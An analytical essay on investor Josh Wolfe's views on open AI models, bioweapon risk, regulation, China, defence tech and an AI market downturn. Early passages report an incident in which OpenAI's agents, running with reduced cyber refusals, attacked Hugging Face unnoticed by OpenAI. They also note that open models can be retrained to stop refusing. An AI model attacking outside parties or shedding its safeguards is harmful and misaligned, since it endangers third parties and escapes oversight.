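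The same incident also shows what refusals are for. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were running with "reduced cyber refusals". Hugging Face itself said that its trouble with the filters was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. Wolfe's remedy removes the safeguard along with the nuisance, because if users can keep trying models until one agrees, the most permissive model sets the limit for everyone, including people who want to do serious harm.

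Crichton nearly raised this objection. He had been reading *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, a novel that ends with the idea that people should fear robots because they will never rebel, so a dictator could rely on them completely. Wolfe replied that he did want machines to rebel, but by correcting errors, as a spellchecker does, and not by refusing. That wouldn't stop a dictator whose order contains no error to correct.

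Another problem with open models is that nobody can recall them, whereas the owner of a closed model can change it or switch it off. A developer can take down the download page but can't reach the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights online.

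In Lux Capital's *Lux Q3 2023 Report*, the letter behind the episode, Wolfe argued that open systems "trend to truth" because outsiders can find and fix their mistakes. His example was Hugging Face, where researchers around the world can correct one another's models. But a correction produces a new version and leaves the old copies unchanged. That matters far more if the old version gives good instructions for making a pathogen than if it gets a date wrong.

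The letter calls Hugging Face a "Lux-family company". Wolfe did not mention Lux's stake when he recommended the company on the podcast. Hugging Face depends on developers publishing their models, so Lux would stand to lose if governments restricted this. He may well have invested because he already believed in open models, and the stake doesn't make him wrong, but he should have told listeners about it.

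LeCun has since made a stronger case for openness in a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He warned that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI, and that a handful of American and Chinese companies could end up controlling it. This is a much bigger political danger than a chatbot refusing a request. LeCun also called the risks from cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with restrictions on the printing press in the 15th century. The comparison is weak because AI, unlike a printing press, can carry out the instructions it produces.

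### Viruses and vaccines

Crichton asked what would happen if someone downloaded Ebola, printed it on a home machine and started an epidemic. Wolfe called this a very unlikely event with enormous consequences. If somebody was about to unlock a virus, he said, others had to be able to unlock the vaccine, and he expected charities, start-ups and international efforts to do it. He was confident that "whatever threat is identified, we will have a counter-solution". As evidence, he said an Ebola vaccine had taken about five years, while the Covid vaccine had taken weeks or even days, not counting the slower work of distributing it.

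Those days covered only the design stage. Moderna settled on its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. By then Covid had killed more than 1.5 million people. Some viruses still have no vaccine, including HIV, which scientists identified in the early 1980s.

An attacker can choose the pathogen and the timing, and could release several pathogens at once. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen and then protect billions of people. But defenders have far more money and expertise, and making a virus takes laboratory skill as well as information. They also have defences that work against many pathogens, such as masks, air filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Defence might therefore keep up. However, people have to build most of these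 defences before an attack, when there is little profit in them, and Wolfe didn't explain who would pay.

*AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. Anthropic can look for such attempts because it runs its models on its own service, but the developer of an open model can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

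Wolfe's other answer to Crichton was that caution also causes deaths. He said that applying the precautionary principle to AI would hold back treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and that one of the patients who died might have become a brilliant cancer researcher.

This is a serious point, but judging it requires numbers, and Wolfe gave none. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that delaying AI by a year also meant waiting a year longer for a treatment that would save a tenth of them. A million more people would die. If the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000, it would save 800,000 lives on average, counting only people now alive, and Wolfe would be right by a narrow margin. If it cut the chance by one in 1,000, it would save 8 million, and he would be wrong.

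He also treated precaution as all or nothing, but a rule against releasing open models that give expert help with pathogens would not affect most Alzheimer's research.

### Self-regulation

By the time of the recording, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI, 28 countries had signed a declaration on its risks at Bletchley Park in England, and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Wolfe opposed government regulation. He said companies should regulate themselves by "basically doing the right thing" and compared AI to search and software, which he hadn't wanted governments to regulate either. As in his argument about mergers, he trusted new competitors to deal with any company that became too powerful.

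Competition can punish a company for treating its customers badly, but it does less to protect outsiders, and Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's test. Companies also can't correct errors they haven't noticed. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI reportedly did not know what its agents had done until Hugging Face described the attack in public.

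OpenAI's conduct afterwards gives Wolfe more support. It let three outside researchers work in its offices for six days and showed them more than a thousand records of what the agents had done and thought. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their report. METR admitted that, while drafting, it was aware the report might discourage other companies from making similar invitations.

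METR now wants companies to log these incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of others across the major AI companies. As long as participation is voluntary, a company with something to hide can decline. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that if Congress won't act on AI, the states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

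Wolfe already invests in an industry that works under the precautionary principle. Nobody may sell a new medicine in the United States until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. In the same conversation, Wolfe said that drugs found with AI would still have to go through clinical trials, and he seemed to accept this as part of the balance he was calling for. He could reply that most software is harmless and easy to fix. That is a good reason not to regulate most AI, but it doesn't apply to a model that could help someone make Ebola.

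Even LeCun may see more of a place for rules than Wolfe does. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, an account of a 2025 talk, he expects future AI systems to have guardrails built into their design, and compares these systems to aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. He was describing a different kind of system from today's language models, so his confidence doesn't necessarily extend to the chatbots Wolfe was discussing.

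### Wolfe and effective accelerationism

Wolfe's opposition to regulation puts him close to e/acc, a movement he criticised in the same episode. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had helped popularise it in October 2023 with a manifesto for techno-optimism, which Jones (2023) called a "hallucination" in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*. Wolfe said that people in the movement wanted to run over anyone in their way. He thought part of the appeal was tribal, because founders who joined signalled to investors that they were "backable" and on the right side.

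Wolfe also thought techno-utopians promised too much. In the letter, he wrote that people would not cure every disease or live forever, and that the more cheerleaders a technology needs, the less likely it is to last. His examples included the Segway, Google Glass and crypto, which had been one of his own eight arrows about a year earlier. He took the same middle position a year later in Lux Capital's *The Titanic Lessons of VC with Josh Wolfe*, where he compared techno-utopians to Epimetheus, the Titan who acts on impulse without foreseeing the consequences.

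On policy, though, he and the accelerationists mostly agree. He said he shared their dislike of government regulation, and he repeated their warning that China or Russia would get ahead if America slowed down. Bihr, a critic, quotes a passage of the manifesto that lists "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the enemies of technology. Wolfe also plays down existential risk and rejects the precautionary principle.

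Wolfe wanted to add restraint, which he compared to a car's seat belt and mirrors. He said it should come from criticism and error correction, not regulation. But carmakers sold seat belts as an optional extra for years, until American lawmakers made them compulsory in the 1960s.

Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had published an essay that same week with a more developed alternative. He shared Wolfe's enthusiasm for technology and distrust of central control, but argued that people should deliberately speed up technologies that favour defence, because the pursuit of profit would not reliably produce them. This argument would have helped Wolfe answer the question about Ebola, since it gives a reason why the vaccine might be ready in time. Crichton brought up the essay when he asked about e/acc, but Wolfe talked about Musk instead.

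## The 2025 and 2026 interviews on China, defence and an AI crash

By early 2025 Wolfe was talking less about whether AI might escape control and more about what could slow it down. The Knowledge Project released its interview with him on 4 March, but probably recorded it on 3 February, because he mentioned that OpenAI's Deep Research had come out within the past day. Operator, OpenAI's first agent for browsing the web, was then less than two weeks old. A week before the interview, alarm over a cheap model from DeepSeek had cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day.

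### Biology, the web and automated laboratories

Wolfe said that biology can't go faster than its chemical reactions, and that Operator "can only move at the speed of the web". Operator used websites the way a person does, clicking and waiting for the next page, so a smarter model would still have to wait. Wolfe admitted that the subject interested him partly because he knew little about it.

He expected companies to redesign their websites for AI visitors. He also predicted the death of APIs, the channels through which one company's software requests data from another's. An agent could avoid the fees and legal agreements by acting as if it were the customer. Agents did start shopping this way, and Amazon sued Perplexity over one in November 2025. But APIs look far from dead, because software companies have built new ones especially for agents.

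Wolfe was "absolutely convinced" that machines would do science around the clock. In his example, a scientist on a beach in the Bahamas thinks of a hypothesis. An AI checks the literature and the patents, then sends instructions to a laboratory run by robots. When the results come back, it asks whether to repeat the experiment with 10 millilitres of something instead of 5. Wolfe worried that robots would not make lucky mistakes like the one that led to the discovery of penicillin, so he wanted to program in some randomness.

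Wolfe thought AI would produce far more ideas and experimental designs, but somebody would still have to make the compound and wait for the reaction. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where a trial can take years to show whether patients live longer, but it matters much less in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. He also admitted Lux had invested in companies of this kind and "they haven't worked".

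One of Wolfe's ideas was to have AI look for connections between papers that don't cite each other. Don Swanson, an information scientist, did this by hand in 1986, when he linked research on fish oil to research on a circulation disorder. Wolfe asked for "spurious correlations", presumably meaning surprising ones. Correlations that really are spurious would be a problem, because a machine that compares thousands of papers will find many patterns that are only coincidence.

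The programme's description presents separating truth from noise as a greater risk than AI itself. According to The Knowledge Project's summary, Wolfe reads 40 newspapers a day and puts the same question to several AI models to find where they differ. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the models learned from much of the same text and can share a mistake.

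### Inference on phones

Wolfe's most specific forecast was that "30 to 50% of your inference" may happen on smartphones. The show's summary has him predicting that this will happen, but he was more cautious in the transcript and gave no date. He reasoned that a phone already holds its owner's messages, photos and health data, so a small model on the phone could use them without sending them to a data centre.

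That would favour memory makers, because a model has to sit in memory while it runs. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which is half the memory of many phones. Wolfe preferred SK Hynix to its rivals because he thought Samsung was becoming slow and bureaucratic, like Intel, and that American export controls would hold back Micron more than a Korean company. The point about export controls was already weak, since Washington had extended its controls on advanced memory to Korean manufacturers two months earlier.

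Wolfe was right that memory would boom, but mostly for the wrong reason. The demand came from data centres, which made phone memory scarce and expensive, and so made it harder to run AI on a phone. "Your inference" may also be a small part of all inference, because an agent that works for hours in a data centre uses far more computing power than answering a question about someone's calendar.

The timing of a sale mattered too. Cahn (2026) recalls in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that in June everyone wanted SK Hynix and memory companies were worth $1 trillion each. By the end of November, he writes, nobody in Silicon Valley would admit to having owned SK Hynix.

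### Chinese talent and American research

On 6 June 2025 Wolfe told ChinaTalk that the United States was throwing away its lead in science. The Trump administration was cancelling research grants and trying to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students. Wolfe argued that nobody can know in advance which research will prove useful, so a country has to support many talented people and wait. Google came out of Stanford, and the biotech company Genentech came out of the University of California. He thought China would gain most if America turned talented people away.

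He supported this with figures of uneven quality. He said that half the world's AI graduates come from China, as does 38% of the AI and computer science workforce in the United States. These look like garbled versions of numbers from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. MacroPolo found that 47% of the top researchers took their first degrees in China. Among top researchers working in America, 38% had Chinese first degrees and 37% had American ones. These figures describe top researchers, not all graduates or workers. Wolfe also said the Chinese group was ahead by "35-37%", when the gap was one percentage point.

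Wolfe's claim that Harvard leads *Nature*'s university ranking, with Chinese universities in the next nine places, broadly fits the Nature Index. But the index counts papers in selected science journals, which favours large universities and leaves out the conferences where most AI research appears. In a September 2025 Barron's interview, *A Venture Capitalist on Investing in Science, China, and More*, he said China was ahead in about 40 of 44 scientific fields. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had counted 37 of 44 in 2023, based on highly cited papers rather than working technology.

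Two of his other claims were wrong. He said Washington had cut science funding in 20 of the past 22 years, but the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from about $27 billion in 2003 to $47 billion in 2024, roughly in line with inflation. He also said foreign students had fallen from about 25% of the student body to 12–15%. In 2023–24 they made up about 6%, and their number was at a record high. Wolfe described a long decline, but much of the damage he worried about had begun only in the year he spoke.

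His remedy was to give visas to talented people from anywhere and let their parents come too, because authoritarian governments can use relatives at home as leverage. In the Knowledge Project interview, he proposed automatic visas for foreigners educated in America who agree to work for American companies for five years. He pointed to the European refugees who helped build the atomic bomb.

The main objection is that some visitors may take secrets home. Wolfe accepted that foreign governments might be funding "bad actors" at universities, but called this a separate issue. The issues are connected, because spies and scientists enter on the same visa. But more than four in five Chinese citizens who earn American science doctorates are still in the country five years later, so a broad ban would mostly keep out people who would have stayed.

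### Lux's $100 million for early research

Lux responded to the cuts by setting aside $100 million of its latest $1.2 billion fund for scientists who had lost their grants. The money buys licences and shares, as an investment rather than charity. Lux had started about 25 companies from university research, usually once the science was 90% proven. Now it would accept ideas with an even chance of failing. It could also place a project with a company it already partly owned. One scientist, for example, had called about materials that resist radiation in space, and Lux had stakes in 17 space companies.

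This follows Wolfe's rule about investing where capital is scarce, and he told Barron's that he was acting "out of capital interest, not philanthropy". The NIH spends more than $100 million on an average day, and Wolfe called the fund a drop in the bucket. He said that other venture firms could not replace the government either, because basic research has no market.

He told Barron's that the pendulum would swing back. Congress did reject most of the deep cuts proposed for 2026, but some laboratories had already closed by then.

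### Whose models other countries use

Wolfe doubted that America could stop China by withholding chips. He told Barron's that restrictions would only push Chinese engineers to find clever ways around them. DeepSeek's efficient model supports him, but the company's founder had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his main problem, so controls can slow a competitor without stopping it.

Wolfe thought the more important contest was over whose models the rest of the world used. He wanted people in poorer countries to have American models, open or closed, because Chinese ones avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. People who get their information from these Chinese models would absorb the censorship.

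Poorer countries have a strong reason to choose models they can download for free, and by 2025 many of the best were Chinese. Hugging Face used one after the July 2026 break-in. The censorship can be removed. In February 2025 Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's model that it had retrained to answer the forbidden questions. This supports Wolfe's argument that outsiders can correct open models, although most people will probably use whatever version comes with their phone or app.

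Some governments want to depend on neither country. Lux Capital has invested in Sakana AI, which it lists as a maker of "nature-inspired foundation models in Japan". Wolfe was impressed that Sakana had made a recent model with about eight graphics chips, when the leading labs were using 100,000. But the company's best-known evolutionary method combines open models that others have trained, which makes a national model much cheaper to build. A country that relies on this method still needs others to publish the original models.

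### Defence

Wolfe told ChinaTalk that it is always dangerous to say "this time is different", but that defence felt very different. He pointed to an American military budget of nearly $1 trillion and a shift towards autonomous systems, AI software and satellites. In the Knowledge Project's summary, he argues that a $300,000 drone could neutralise a trillion-dollar aircraft carrier. America's newest carrier cost about $13 billion, so the trillion-dollar figure is far too high. The principle is still sound, since Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with sea drones that cost about $300,000 each. But nobody has sunk a carrier that way, and a carrier has many more defences.

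Cheap drones also depend on parts that America often buys from China, its main rival. Wolfe says 70–80% of the motors in humanoid robots come from China, according to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Reflect Orbital, Basic Capital, the collapse of science funding* (2025), a summary of one of his appearances on the technology show TBPN.

Lux profits if governments agree with Wolfe about defence. Aerospace and defence made up about a third of its activity by January 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on Lux Capital's $1.5B fund, the bifurcation of venture* (2026). Its holdings include Anduril, the drone-boat maker Saildrone and Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. Wolfe described Applied Intuition as one of the few businesses with positive cash flow among the 350 to 400 that Lux had backed in two decades. Most of the others presumably had to keep raising money,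 which becomes much harder in a crash.

Even so, he calls a bubble in defence inevitable in TBPN Digest's *Josh Wolfe on defense tech bubble risks, sail drone's pivot to gray* (2025). Some institutions won't invest directly in weapons for ethical reasons, but some of their money reaches defence companies anyway through funds that invest in other funds. This explains how extra money gets in but doesn't show that there will be too much, because that also depends on how many weapons governments buy.

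### Start-ups that lose their leaders

On 16 April 2025, days after Trump's tariffs had shaken the stock market, Wolfe discussed interest rates and the gap between private and public valuations in RiskReversal Pod's *De-Lux Tech Talk with Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital* (2025). A private company's official value usually dates from its last sale of shares, so it can stay high for months after similar listed companies have fallen, until the company needs more money or a buyer.

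When he returned to Odd Lots in September, he was worried that start-up investors could also lose out because large companies were hiring a start-up's best people without buying the company. The episode called this a threat to Silicon Valley's "social contract". Employees accept lower pay in return for share options, and investors put up money, because both expect part of the price if the company is sold. If a large company hires only the leaders, everyone else may be left with shares in a company that has lost the people who made it valuable.

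Google had done something similar in July 2025. It paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, but most of the staff stayed behind. Within days, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and promised that every employee would benefit financially.

Investors don't always lose in these licensing deals, as Nvidia's deal with Groq showed. The harm depends on the size of the licence fee and who gets it. A start-up could protect its staff with contracts under which their options pay out if the founders leave in such a deal.

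Wolfe had earlier blamed strict merger policy for these arrangements. They continued under Trump, whose officials were friendlier to mergers but kept Biden's merger guidelines. Regulation may therefore explain part of their appeal, but they also let a buyer move quickly and choose whom to hire.

### The failure of venture firms

Wolfe told Barron's that about half of America's nearly 3,000 small venture firms might disappear within a few years. He said many had kept too little money in reserve to keep supporting their companies, higher interest rates had made investors more cautious, and partners would fall out over poor returns. A large investor in Lux told him the figure would be 90%. By January 2026, TBPN Digest reports, Wolfe thought that investor might be right. In June, Fortune's *Term Sheet* gave his forecast as more than half by the end of the decade.

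The direction is plausible, since American venture fundraising fell 35% in 2025. But venture firms rarely go bankrupt. One that can't raise another fund may spend years managing its old investments, so Wolfe should say whether he would count it as dead.

Wolfe expects a handful of giants to survive, along with about a dozen firms raising funds of $1 billion to $3 billion. His own firm, Lux, had just raised $1.5 billion. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the giants, are more worried about mid-sized firms. *顶尖风投谈“AI改变投资逻辑*, 董's account of their September 2026 podcast, reports that the discussion favoured very large firms and small specialists. Both forecasts therefore favour firms of the forecaster's own size. One podcast guest said that only 20 of 3,000 American firms had consistently tripled their investors' money over 20 years.

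### Index funds and the Nasdaq

Garfinkle reports that in the June 2026 podcast Wolfe described a fall of perhaps 10–15% in the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, with most of the losses among the seven largest companies. He called this a "lower probability, high magnitude outcome" but gave no odds for it. The 10% odds he mentioned in the same interview were for a food crisis in Europe. Fortune's description of the podcast is less careful, saying the AI boom is "headed for a crash" that will wipe out trillions of dollars.

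His explanation starts with index funds, which buy every company in an index in proportion to its market value. Suppose an index contains one company worth $80 billion and another worth $20 billion. Of every dollar invested, 80 cents goes to the large company and 20 cents to the small one, whatever their prospects. If a saver takes that dollar from a manager who had split it evenly, the large company gains 30 cents and the small one loses 30. Years of such switching could push up the share prices of the largest companies regardless of their profits. Wolfe thinks this could reverse, and that investors who buy cheap shares would then do well.

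Wolfe's argument is weakest on what would set off the reversal. An index fund doesn't have to sell when prices fall, because the value of its holdings falls along with the index. It sells when savers withdraw their money, and many of them are saving for retirement and keep buying every month. The Nasdaq fell by more than 20% between December 2024 and April 2025, well past Wolfe's threshold, and was back at a record by the end of June.

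Wolfe had been less sure of the mechanism in March 2025. He told The Knowledge Project that he didn't know what would end the dominance of index funds, except perhaps news that a few active managers were clearly beating the market. He also said that collapses usually need a lot of borrowed money, and that he couldn't see much of it in ordinary shares. The 2026 scenario includes the successful managers but not the borrowing.

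He named his wife, Lauren Taylor Wolfe, as one of the investors who might benefit, then said the idea was not self-serving for him as a venture investor. But he had told ChinaTalk that she manages the family's money. She had taken a similar position in torre.news' *Investor Lauren Taylor Wolfe says we are 'absolutely' in an AI bubble* (2025).

By his account, the couple have profited from this kind of bet before. In late 2024, when everyone around him seemed certain of an American golden age, he told her to buy put options, which pay out if prices fall far enough. The options did very well when the tariffs hit. Such options usually expire worthless, but they are cheap enough that an investor can sensibly buy them without believing a crash is likely.

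### The market in late 2026

Parts of the AI market were in trouble within months of the Fortune interview. *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) reported in August that American regulators were investigating the near-collapse of Situational Awareness, a prominent AI hedge fund. By 30 November, the AI market had been "nosediving", according to Cahn, who blamed unsustainable spending on data centres and circular deals like the one Wolfe had described between Google and Anthropic in 2023. These causes have little to do with Wolfe's theory about index funds.

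The clearest warning was the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which borrows money to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. *AI泡沫破了吗？*, 鲍's account of an October podcast, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya on that price, which had reached about 9.5% of the debt per year. If lenders lose 60% when a company defaults, the usual assumption, this implies a default risk of 9.5 ÷ 60, or about 16%, per year and about 55% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking it on, but lenders were clearly worried. CoreWeave's customers pay fixed prices, so higher interest rates directly reduce its profits.

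The investors on that podcast still thought this was ordinary turbulence. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, pointed out that CoreWeave says it recovers the cost of its chips in two and a half years, while a typical contract lasts five. Amazon's chief executive had told another guest that computing power would remain scarce beyond 2028.

Anthropic's reported results are stronger evidence against a collapse in demand. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted gross margin of 85%, and was generating cash. The results are also evidence against Wolfe's claim on The Knowledge Project that AI models would become cheap commodities and that developers without private data would be "sort of screwed".

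Another argument against a crash is that the biggest spenders can afford their mistakes. In a16z's *Why This Isn't the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, contrasts the $40 billion debt of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed in 2002, with the hundreds of billions of dollars today's technology giants hold. He thinks share prices could fall without bringing down the wider system. His argument is more reassuring about Google or Microsoft than about CoreWeave, which has $35 billion of debt and needs to raise as much again.

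Healthy demand doesn't rule out Wolfe's forecast either. A 20% fall from Nvidia's August value would by itself erase $1 trillion, even if the company's sales kept growing. Cahn himself thinks the technology has never been stronger. Wolfe appears to have given no interview on AI since June, so it isn't known whether he regards the autumn's losses as the crash he forecast.
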